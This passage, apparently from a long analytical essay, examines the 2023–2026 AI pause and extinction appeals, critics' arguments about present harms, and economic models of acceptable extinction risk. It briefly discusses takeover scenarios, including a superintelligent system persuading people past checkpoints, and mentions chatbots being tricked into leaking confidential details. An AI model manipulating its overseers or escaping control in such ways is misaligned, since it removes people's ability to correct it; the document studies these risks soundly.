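Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was far more alarmed than most of the people the students interviewed, but he did not sign the pause letter. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected everyone who had signed. He refrained because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. The letter was about AI that could compete with humans, while he thought the crucial question was what would happen once AI became more intelligent than humans.

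Yudkowsky predicted that everyone would die if development continued. He wanted an international ban, with governments prepared to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Nate Soares, the executive director of Yudkowsky's own organisation, signed the letter.

A person's view of a pause can differ from their decision to sign. By his own account, Yudkowsky preferred a pause to no pause, so he would count as a supporter under the substitution test. Classifying people by their signatures would instead group him with Yann LeCun, who also did not sign but whose estimate of the danger was at the opposite extreme. One commenter on Yudkowsky's article on the forum LessWrong agreed with most of it but still planned to sign the pause letter, because even an imperfect letter could build momentum and let people know what others thought.

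Other readers argued about whether probability settled the matter. One put the risk at about 1% and feared that restricting AI would delay life-extending medicine by years or decades, and that hundreds of millions of people or more would die as a result. This reader called the dispute "ultimately a question of probabilities", reasoning that most people would reject Yudkowsky's proposals at 1% and accept them at 50%. Another replied that they would also say "full speed ahead" at 1%, but thought the risk was much higher. These two apparently had similar thresholds and disagreed about the probability. A third objected that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million, and that such a risk would justify several decades of safety research. This reader's threshold was lower, although research is also a much smaller demand than a worldwide ban.

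Two months later Yudkowsky did sign the extinction statement. He told Fast Company that it sounded true both to people who thought the problem was more or less under control and to people who expected AI to kill everyone by default. Sullivan, in *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI?*, quotes him as calling it "a tent large enough to include me". Schneier, who did not expect extinction at all, also signed.

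A signature on either appeal is reasonable evidence that a person wanted more caution about AI. The signatories mostly shared this attitude, which Stevenson would call agreement in attitude, but their beliefs about extinction ranged from Schneier's to Yudkowsky's. A signature is therefore weak evidence of a person's probability estimate. It doesn't show their threshold either, because a person with a modest estimate and a low threshold can sign for the same reason as a person with a high estimate and a high threshold.

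Comparing a person's choices on both appeals is more informative than looking at either one alone. Meyer (2023) observed that Sam Altman and other leading figures signed only the extinction statement. If they meant what they signed, they thought the danger deserved attention and had some other reason for not backing a pause. They may have thought that a pause would require giving up too much, that it would not reduce the risk, or that it was too early.

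### The 2025 superintelligence statement

The Future of Life Institute later made a much stronger demand in its *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

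The scientific condition is about danger, although the signatories don't say how safe superintelligence would have to be. The public condition is about consent, so the prohibition would remain even if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be perfectly safe, as long as most people still did not want to live among machines that surpassed them at everything. A signatory who took the text literally would then have to support the prohibition even with a P(doom) of zero. In practice the two conditions may be closely connected, because many people might consent once scientists assured them that the technology was safe.

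The signatories emphasised different parts of the argument. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, quotes Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, as complaining that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether this was acceptable. Stuart Russell described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures, given that the developers themselves saw a significant chance of extinction. His argument depends on probability, not on consent. Yuval Noah Harari thought superintelligence was unnecessary because controllable AI tools could provide AI's benefits more safely. If he is right, a prohibition would give up little, so even a fairly small danger would justify it. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral as well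 as dangerous.

Some of the criticism was practical and did not concern probabilities or values. The Center for AI Safety reported in its newsletter that Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, and others had objected to the lack of detail about how a moratorium would work and to the difficulty of enforcing one. The blogger Scott Alexander answered that a statement of consensus could motivate people to work out the details.

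### The 2026 letter by laboratory employees

Nine months later Ball, by then at OpenAI, himself signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal that employees of the leading AI laboratories published on 28 July 2026. The list had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, when the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied it that day. A week later, Gottheimer (2026) reported more than 1,300 in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

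The employees warned of "a real risk" that AI would soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, because AI might take over much of the work of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI progress. They did not mention extinction, give a probability, or ask anyone to slow down immediately. Ball said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

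The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that this careful wording made so many signatures possible. The organisers had separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one, written of "pacing" where earlier campaigners had written of a pause, and left out the full extent of the existential threat. People could therefore sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk.

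Signatories' comments suggest he was right. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought the most likely outcomes were good, but the chance of a catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. An anonymous Google employee preferred to spend time understanding AI "even if the risk is very low". Yet Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them, and David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon.

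Preparing tools requires far less sacrifice than stopping research. Large differences in P(doom) therefore need not affect the verdict, as with Clara and David's pause that required little sacrifice. Some signatories still worried about possible harms. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI was deeply wary of how any government might use such powerful technology. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good, but he signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than one that governments improvised in a crisis.

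Soares, who had signed the pause letter, criticised the new one for playing down the danger. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either the security failures laboratories were already dealing with or the replacement of humanity by machines. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but thought a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signatures.

Soares also objected to the opening, in which the employees wrote that a better future was "not guaranteed". He said experts disagreed about whether AI had a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it immediately. His point was that even the lowest estimate is far above the risk people accept from a bridge, so nobody would need to settle the dispute about probability before acting. Someone who expects AI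 to cure major diseases may accept more risk from AI than from a bridge, and could then agree with Soares about the numbers and still want to keep building.

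## Present harms against future catastrophe

Many critics of the pause letter and the extinction statement thought the signatories were worrying about the wrong people. They argued that AI was already contributing to wrongful arrests, spreading falsehoods and shifting power from workers to companies, while extinction was speculative. This objection seems to be partly about values, and Ben, who puts people alive today ahead of preventing an unlikely disaster, might well share it. But most of the critics also made factual claims, saying that extinction was very unlikely, that talk of it drew attention away from present harms, or that the talk helped AI companies. A critic who relied on those claims might have changed sides if they had turned out to be false.

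### The critics and their four arguments

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, objected that the pause letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They named three: companies were exploiting workers and taking data on a massive scale, synthetic media were reproducing oppression and degrading the information people rely on, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. They agreed with some of the letter's requests, such as watermarks for synthetic media. They also wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products generate.

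In AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan agreed that misinformation, the effect on work, and safety were among AI's main risks, but thought the Future of Life Institute had chosen the speculative version of each. The institute warned of a flood of propaganda, but Kapoor and Narayanan worried more about people trusting careless output, such as the 77 financial advice articles the news site CNET drafted with an automated tool, of which 41 contained errors. On work, the institute asked about automating all jobs, while they pointed to the workers who earned less than $2 an hour filtering toxic text for ChatGPT. On safety, they were concerned about hackers, who could already trick chatbots into leaking confidential details, rather than the loss of control of civilisation that the institute feared.

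Three more replies followed the extinction statement. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Narayanan published *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* on the same day. In June, the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. In July, four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, published the essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*.

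These critics used four arguments, often in the same paragraph.

| Argument | Premises | Main critics |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | AI is extremely unlikely to cause extinction. Extremely unlikely dangers should not be global priorities. | Richards and colleagues |
| Value | AI is harming people now. They have a stronger claim to help than people who might die in a future catastrophe. | Gebru and colleagues |
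| Distraction | Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited. Talk of extinction uses up some that would otherwise go to present harms. | Kapoor and Narayanan; Richards and colleagues; the editors of *Nature* |
| Motive and power | Talk of extinction makes AI look powerful and its makers look indispensable. People who gain from a warning should not decide how society responds to it. | The editors of *Nature*; Kapoor and Narayanan; Lazar, Howard and Narayanan |

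### Whether extinction is too unlikely to be a priority

Richards and colleagues argued in the most detail that AI was unlikely to cause human extinction. They wrote that species have driven others to extinction by competing with them for resources, hunting them or changing their environment. They thought AI could not do any of these by itself. People supply its electricity, chips and networks, so even a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive until machines could run the mines, ships, power stations and factories. It could kill on a vast scale if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build autonomous ones. At each of these steps, people could see the danger growing and intervene.

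A superintelligent system might persuade people to let it past a checkpoint. Richards and colleagues replied that the best defence was to work on the scams and manipulation that AI already makes possible. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* is more pessimistic about any checkpoint that comes after someone has built such a system, because the system would by definition be far better than people at planning and persuasion. The paper treats the pause letter as a proposal to intervene at an earlier checkpoint.

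Even if extinction is unlikely, people still have to decide how unlikely it must be before they can ignore it. Richards and colleagues pointed out that societies spend little on deflecting asteroids because a strike is so improbable. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replied to *Nature* that the worse a disaster would be, the more improbable it must be before people can safely ignore it. He suggested the serious accident rate in commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk to the whole species. By that standard, calling extinction "unlikely" is not nearly enough to dismiss it.

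Richards and colleagues gave no figure. In interviews that September, Blake Richards compared estimates of the danger to guesses about the colour of a long-extinct dinosaur. Palaeontologists could hold a poll and report a probability for each colour, but none of them would know the answer. If he is right, nobody can be confident that the chance of extinction is 10%, or that it is below one in 10 million.

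Richards thought AI researchers in 2023 were in the position of climate scientists in the 1970s, before the data were clear. He would have made AI safety a priority if the evidence had been more like that on climate around 2000, which makes him more like Anna than Ben. He would also have supported the extinction statement if it had said only that researchers needed to consider extinction, so part of his objection was to the words "global priority".

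Lazar, Howard and Narayanan granted that the advances of 2023 had perhaps made a rogue AI more likely. But they thought most signatories believed runaway AI was still some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could foresee. They wrote that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, industry leaders should shut down their data centres immediately. This was partly an accusation of inconsistency, but it suggests that they too would have accepted drastic measures if they had thought the danger was near.

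Narayanan's own position is hard to determine. Techdirt quotes him calling the pause letter's questions about nonhuman minds "ridiculous", but also quotes a tweet in which he called them "valid long-term concerns" that people had used to divert attention from present harms. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025), by 2025 he and Kapoor described AI as a "normal" technology comparable to electricity.

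An argument from probability can go out of date. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) defends a low probability estimate by arguing that none of the things needed for a takeover, including AI that improves itself, had appeared in 60 years of research. That claim was already doubtful in 2025. In May, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that designs algorithms, had cut training time by about 1% for Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

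### Whether people harmed now have a stronger claim

Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". She and her co-authors listed people already being harmed by AI, including immigrants facing automated border surveillance, content moderators with post-traumatic stress, and artists whose work companies had used without payment. Hanna and Bender's Scientific American article, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, added wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and housing discrimination.

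Most of the reasons to help these people first are not about values. One is about probability, since their injuries are certain and a catastrophe may never happen. Another is about what works. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that society could reduce present harms without waiting for an unpredictable scientific advance. They also distinguished important risks from urgent ones, and it makes sense to deal with an urgent problem first if the other can wait. Whether the other can wait depends on how fast AI advances and how long it takes to make AI safe.

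Kapoor and Narayanan also objected on practical grounds that a pause would not contain the technology. Language models are far cheaper to build than nuclear weapons, the knowledge to build them is widespread, and in 2023 a laptop could already run a model in the same class as GPT-3. In the threshold formula, this means a low r, the share of the risk that a pause would remove. A low r raises the threshold for supporting a pause, however a person weighs the claims of present and future people. They also pointed out that a pause on new models would do nothing for people whom existing models had harmed.

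To isolate the value, suppose two policies cost the same, and each is certain to save a thousand people, one this year and the other in 2060. A person who prefers the first gives more weight to people in need today. The critics rarely said which they would prefer. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan wanted institutions that could deal with both existing and future risks, and Richards and colleagues did not want research on extinction to stop. They may have cared about future people as much as the signatories did.

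Gebru and colleagues came closest to a pure argument about values, because their argument was partly about justice. They held that companies were hurting particular people for profit, that the builders of AI should be accountable for the harm, and that the people harmed should have a say in what happens next. These claims do not require ranking a death today above a death in 2060, and the duty to compensate an artist or a content moderator does not depend on how likely AI is to destroy humanity.

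### Whether talk of extinction displaces attention

The distraction argument depends on a causal claim. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that science-fiction fears had "sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from pressing risks. Sarah Myers West, the managing director of the AI Now Institute, made the same complaint about regulation and enforcement.

Richards and colleagues explained that this might happen because governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people take cues from one another about what deserves attention. In his interview, Richards described a politician who hears a long list of AI risks and remembers only a few. He said extinction is bound to be one of them, and that it takes the place of a warning that current models are biased and nobody should use them to assess mortgages.

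Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk distracts ordinary readers from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines about existential risks from AI, each with a short opening text. Other groups read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

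The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened. The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average ratings. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
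|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | Not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms, 1 to 10 | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the last three rows should contain negative numbers. Only one number is negative, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. The larger third study did not reproduce that result. Participants in that study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, even after reading about extinction.

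*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the study, concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far. Hoes and Gilardi measured reactions to a handful of headlines, and by 2024 even the control group had probably been hearing about AI and extinction for a year. Participants could also rate every harm 9 out of 10, whereas a legislator with time for one hearing has to choose which harm to address. The researchers asked some participants about their support for AI policies, but the main article does not report their answers. Nor can an online survey show what legislators or charitable foundations would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the study as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise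 and regulation an open question.

Existential risk gained political attention and money. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) mentions the British government's 2023 AI summit, a gift of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, a California bill aimed largely at catastrophic risks. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk.

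But politicians kept working on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments*, one of whose authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, notes that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes and other existing problems. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by AI committees in US states, found that 44% of the reports discussed misinformation and none discussed AI pursuing goals of its own.

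Funding for research on present harms also continued. Grunewald, a researcher in AI governance, found that in August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, and $1.1 million to the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Gebru works. Both grants were larger than the foundation's previous ones to the same groups. This is good evidence that funding did not stop, but the groups might have received even more without the extinction statement.

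*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a less visible form of distraction, which could occur without anyone becoming less worried about bias. If officials came to define AI safety as preventing future catastrophes, they would automatically give low priority to research on other harms and would not consult the experts who study them. Developers could then talk constantly about safety while resisting effective regulation.

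### Byrnes's replies, and how priorities compete

After Melanie Mitchell used the distraction argument at the Munk Debate, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who thinks the existential risk is serious, objected to it. By the same logic, he wrote, climate change distracts from obesity, obesity distracts from the attack on the US Capitol, and so on. He also thought present and future problems overlapped, because nobody can easily inspect the inside of a large trained model. This makes it harder to correct a harmful recommendation algorithm today and could make it harder to control a more powerful system later. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, similarly argued that work on current problems could help prevent extinction.

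Byrnes's most important objection was that people who make the distraction argument assume the existential risk is tiny. He believed AI had more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction within 50 years. He thought a risk that high would deserve attention even if it did distract from other serious problems, and that a negligible risk would not be worth thinking about at all. He therefore thought people should argue about the probability. This is persuasive if everyone agrees that 10% is enough to make extinction a priority, but Ben already accepts 10% and still puts other things first.

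One reader answered that priorities do compete, and that a government would deserve criticism if it spent billions on rescuing one man from Mars while neglecting much cheaper ways of helping people. Byrnes accepted that people who give all their charitable money to one cause have none left for another. But he thought a serious comparison would have to estimate how likely each harm was and how many people it would affect, and he doubted that Mitchell had attempted one.

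The competition is easiest to see in specific policies. A government that fears a rogue AI might restrict the release of models that anyone can download, but such releases also let outsiders inspect the technology and make it harder for a few companies to dominate the market. Richards and colleagues concluded that prioritising extinction could get in the way of work on known harms, but that prioritising known harms would not get in the way of preventing extinction. Their second claim holds only if work on known harms also protects people against a catastrophe, or if the risk of catastrophe is small. If the danger is large and needs research of its own, working on other problems first would delay that research.

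Byrnes later suspected that the quarrel was partly about status. Promoting a cause raises the standing of the people associated with it, and one group can gain standing only if another loses it. If he is right, bias researchers could reasonably resent the extinction statement even if their grants and readership were growing, because reporters and ministers were treating others as the authorities on AI's dangers.

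### Whether the warnings serve the companies

*Nature* compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand. It argued that an image of AI as an all-powerful machine encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulating the industry. The critic in *Undark* wrote that "Doomsaying is great marketing," and expected work on extinction to amount to vague papers and workshops, which would cost far less than repairing the damage AI was already doing to jobs and the environment.

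A warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to profit. Motive matters mainly to readers who rely on the speaker's word. Motive is a good reason to give less weight to Sam Altman's signature on the extinction statement, but a weaker reason to discount Geoffrey Hinton's, since he had just left Google. The same caution applies to the critics, including Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who was a vice president at Google and helped write the essay on the illusion of existential risk. He and his co-authors did not argue from motive, and thought most people raising the alarm were sincere.

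It is also doubtful that frightening the public is good for business. *Examining Popular Arguments* points out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that companies which talk about catastrophe risk bringing regulation on themselves.

The argument about power does not depend on anyone's sincerity. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan feared that the rules proposed by industry leaders would cement their own position, and warned against trusting people who wanted to profit from AI to also protect the public from it. Kapoor and Narayanan expected companies to use the fear of misuse as an excuse for secrecy, as OpenAI had already done when it released GPT-4 with very little information about how it worked. Gebru and colleagues agreed with the pause letter that unelected technology leaders should not make decisions about AI, but did not want academics who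 depended on Silicon Valley's money to make them either.

A higher estimate of the danger would not answer these objections and might strengthen them. Someone who came to believe AI had a 20% chance of killing everyone would have more reason to keep it out of the hands of a few executives. That person might well support a government-imposed pause but still refuse to sign a statement alongside the people building AI.

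### Whether the dispute depends on longtermism

Gebru and colleagues traced the pause letter's priorities to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology. Longtermism is the view that the far future has great moral weight, mainly because far more people may live then than are alive now. BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024) criticizes the way present problems such as misinformation and lost privacy look trivial next to such numbers.

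The Conversation's *Let's base AI debates on reality, not extreme fears about the future* instead defines longtermism as the belief that AI poses long-term or existential risks. This definition conflates a value with a probability. A longtermist may think AI is harmless and worry about pandemics, while a parent who has never thought about the distant future may be terrified that AI will kill her children.

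About 8 billion people are alive today, and the death of all of them would be a disaster even if nobody cared about later generations. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, a 0.12% chance means 9.6 million, and a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000.

To see when counting future generations matters, suppose a pause would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth but do as much harm as 100,000 deaths by delaying medicines and neglecting present harms. One person counts only the 8 billion deaths that extinction would cause. Another also counts the loss of future generations, and considers extinction a thousand times worse than those deaths alone.

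| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths a pause would prevent | Supports a pause, counting only the 8 billion? | Supports a pause, counting future generations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 8 million | Yes | Yes |
| 0.12% | 9.6 million | 960,000 | Yes | Yes |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 800 | No | Yes |
| One in a billion | 8 | 0.8 | No | No |

In this example the two people disagree only when the chance of extinction is between one in 8 million and one in 8,000. Above that range, the lives of 8 billion people are enough to justify the pause, and below it, even a thousandfold weight on the future does not justify it. Almost everyone who told reporters in 2023 that extinction was a serious possibility thought the chance was much higher than one in 8,000, so they could support a pause that did this much harm without relying on longtermism.

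The range rises if a pause would do more damage. If the harm was equivalent to 10 million deaths, the person who counted only the 8 billion would need a probability above 1.25% to favor a pause, while the person who also counted future generations would need one above only 1 in 80,000. Both the 1% and the 0.12% estimates fall between those figures, so longtermism could then determine whether people with estimates that were quite ordinary in the debate favored a pause.

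The date of the catastrophe slightly complicates the calculation. Many of the people who would die in 2090 have not been born yet, so someone who counts only people alive today should use a smaller death toll. But most people care what happens to their grandchildren, and they don't need to be longtermists to do so.

A critic may reject this kind of calculation. Richards thought such probabilities had no real evidence behind them, and multiplying a guess by 8 billion still gives a guess. He and his co-authors also compared the reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because the punishment for unbelief is infinite. An infinite loss outweighs everything else at any probability above zero. The table avoids that problem by using a finite loss, which is why the calculation does not favor a pause when the probability is one in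 a billion.

The estimate that a pause would remove a tenth of the risk may be no better founded. Dhanya Sridhar, another of the essay's authors, said in her interview that everyone knows cutting greenhouse gas emissions would limit climate change, but experts disagree about whether pausing AI would make it safer. If a pause would not reduce the risk, it would prevent no deaths, however likely a catastrophe is.

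The objection from justice is more fundamental, because most of the harms that Gebru and colleagues listed are not deaths. A count of expected deaths leaves out an artist whose work a company has taken or a moderator traumatised by the job. It also treats a wrong that a company is committing for profit the same as an accident. A person who thinks victims have a right to redress may refuse to trade it for a small chance of saving millions, just as a court would not excuse a thief who planned to give the money to a hospital. Gebru and colleagues did not say whether any probability of extinction would be high enough to justify that trade.

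## How large a chance of catastrophe is acceptable for the benefits of AI

Gebru and colleagues left that question open, and only a few people have named the chance of catastrophe they would accept. Economists and philosophers have since calculated what chance people should accept, depending on their values and their hopes for AI. Their answers range from under 1% to over 90%.

### Koppel's 1% and Aaronson's 2%

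James Koppel, who signed the pause letter, would have given up powerful AI to avoid "even" a 1% chance of extinction, in Struckman and Kupiec's paraphrase. The word "even" suggests he might have done so for a smaller chance too. He did not think anyone could safely develop systems more powerful than GPT-4.

In *AI safety*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI working on safety, wrote that he sympathised with many of the letter's goals but had declined to sign it. A month before the letter, in *Should GPT exist?*, he had defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept if everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. His examples included a quantum theory of gravity and what came before the Big Bang. He wrote that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%.

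Some readers mistook the 2% risk he would accept for his P(doom). In March he gave a separate estimate in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and favoured continuing with "extreme caution". The two figures are the same, but the first was the risk he would accept in a hypothetical exchange for answers to the great questions. Real AI might never answer them, and it might bring unrelated benefits.

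One reader accepted Aaronson's threshold but thought nobody could reasonably put the probability of catastrophe below about 30%, which would have made AI far too dangerous by Aaronson's own standard. Aaronson would also have reached a different verdict using Koppel's threshold of 1%, since his own estimate was 2%. The two men took opposite sides on the pause letter, yet a modest change in either Aaronson's estimate or his threshold could have led him to support it. He seems to have been willing to change his mind in response to evidence. A week after the letter's printed date, he wrote that one major tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to make him support a pause, but that the story leading from the training of GPT-5 to the death of his children still had too many gaps.

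Other thresholds are less clear. Price's very crude limit of one in 10 million is far stricter than Koppel's. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes that Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have given estimates of roughly 10–25% while their companies keep building AI. This does not necessarily mean they would accept a 25% chance of catastrophe. An executive who expects rivals to build the same systems anyway may think that stopping would remove almost none of the risk, and could continue while fearing extinction as much as Koppel does.

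### Jones's model of wealth against extinction

Stanford economist Charles Jones modelled how the acceptable risk depends on a person's values. He presented the model in the Markus' Academy lecture series on 26 May 2023, four days before the extinction statement, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published it the following year.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) supposes, in the simpler of its two models, that each year of using AI makes people 10% richer but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones made up the 1% for illustration. An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and economists typically value a year of that person's life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. A 1% chance of death therefore costs the equivalent of about 6% of consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so using AI is worthwhile. If the annual risk were 2%, the cost would be about 12%,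 and society should never start using AI.

If society does start, it should eventually stop. Richer people have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar, so at some point the gain no longer outweighs the risk. How soon this happens depends on the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as consumption rises. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value to them of one more dollar. Each doubling then adds the same amount of wellbeing, so wellbeing can grow without limit. When γ is 2, doubling consumption cuts the value of one more dollar by three quarters. Each doubling then adds only half as much wellbeing as the one before, so wellbeing approaches a ceiling.

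Two societies could agree that AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction and differ only in how much they value being very rich. The one that values it more (γ = 1) should use AI for 40 years. It would run a one in three chance of extinction and, if it survived, be 55 times as rich. The one that values it less (γ = 2) should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a 4% risk.

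The second version of the model has a single moment of danger when AI is introduced, and gives a threshold directly:

acceptable risk = 1 − (value of the future without AI ÷ value of the future if AI goes well)

This is the earlier threshold formula applied to giving up AI, which removes the whole risk but also all the benefits. Jones assumes that without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live to 100 on average. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for four kinds of success.

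| γ | 10% annual growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite wealth at once | Infinite wealth, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth is worth surprisingly little when γ is 2. On a scale where an average American's life today scores 6, the highest possible score is 7. Ordinary growth would raise the average score over the coming years to 6.5, after allowing for the lower weight the model puts on later years. Infinite wealth would add only the remaining half point, so the largest extinction risk worth taking for it is 0.5/7, or 7.1%. When γ is 1 or less, there is no highest score, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite wealth, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

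Longer life can justify a larger risk, because the ceiling applies to what money can buy in a year and not to the number of years. Someone with γ = 2 who expects AI to bring only fast growth should refuse a risk above 4.9%, but should accept up to 29% if AI would also double the human lifespan. A high threshold may therefore again depend on a forecast, in this case a medical one.

The planner in the model counts people not yet born but gives less weight to later years. Giving those years more weight can raise or lower the acceptable risk. For γ = 2 and infinite wealth, it falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy more of what the planner values. If lives also become twice as long, the same change in weight raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all later generations would live longer too. In that case, longtermism, which critics blamed for the pause letter,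 could favour building AI despite an enormous risk of extinction.

That result depends on AI being available now or never. A planner who cared about the distant future would lose little by waiting a few decades for safer AI, and Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while the risk can still be reduced. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs* adds pauses to the model. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in his code, and the new results favoured a pause in some cases.

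Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He accepts that many people would consider extinction worse. Their thresholds should be lower than those in the table.

### What a planner would pay to remove the risk

The danger Jones considers ends once AI has arrived safely. *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, also covers later catastrophes. For example, an AI that runs the economy might start out with goals that suit people but fail to correct them when pollution or some other side effect of rapid growth turns out to be deadly.

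Growiec and Prettner's planner also adds up human wellbeing over the long run. With realistic risk aversion, the planner would pay large amounts to remove even a small risk of extinction, and might prefer to do without AI if some risk had to remain. That preference reverses only if wellbeing can rise without limit. Even then, the planner would pay a remarkable amount to make AI safer. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety.

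The ceiling on wellbeing therefore matters much more for whether to build AI than for whether to spend money on making it safe. Two people with very different values of γ could both have signed the extinction statement but disagreed about whether to stop building AI.

### Bostrom's count of people now alive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, the author of *Superintelligence*, reached a far higher threshold by leaving future generations out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Building it would lengthen the average life as long as

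(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any probability of extinction, p, below about 97%. Others have compared the development of AI to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers the comparison with risky surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

The result of this calculation depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the same reasoning would give a threshold of 33%. The calculation also treats a life of 1,400 years as 35 times as good as one of 40. Someone who thought it only twice as good would accept a risk of up to 50%, and someone who thought it 10% better would accept up to 9%. Bostrom tests a mild version of this idea, in which each extra year is worth slightly less than the last, and finds that it lengthens the best waiting times without changing the overall pattern. He also considers the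 view that life beyond about seventy adds little, which would justify much longer waits, but rejects it because he thinks people who hold it are probably picturing the frailty and loneliness of old age, which superintelligence might cure.

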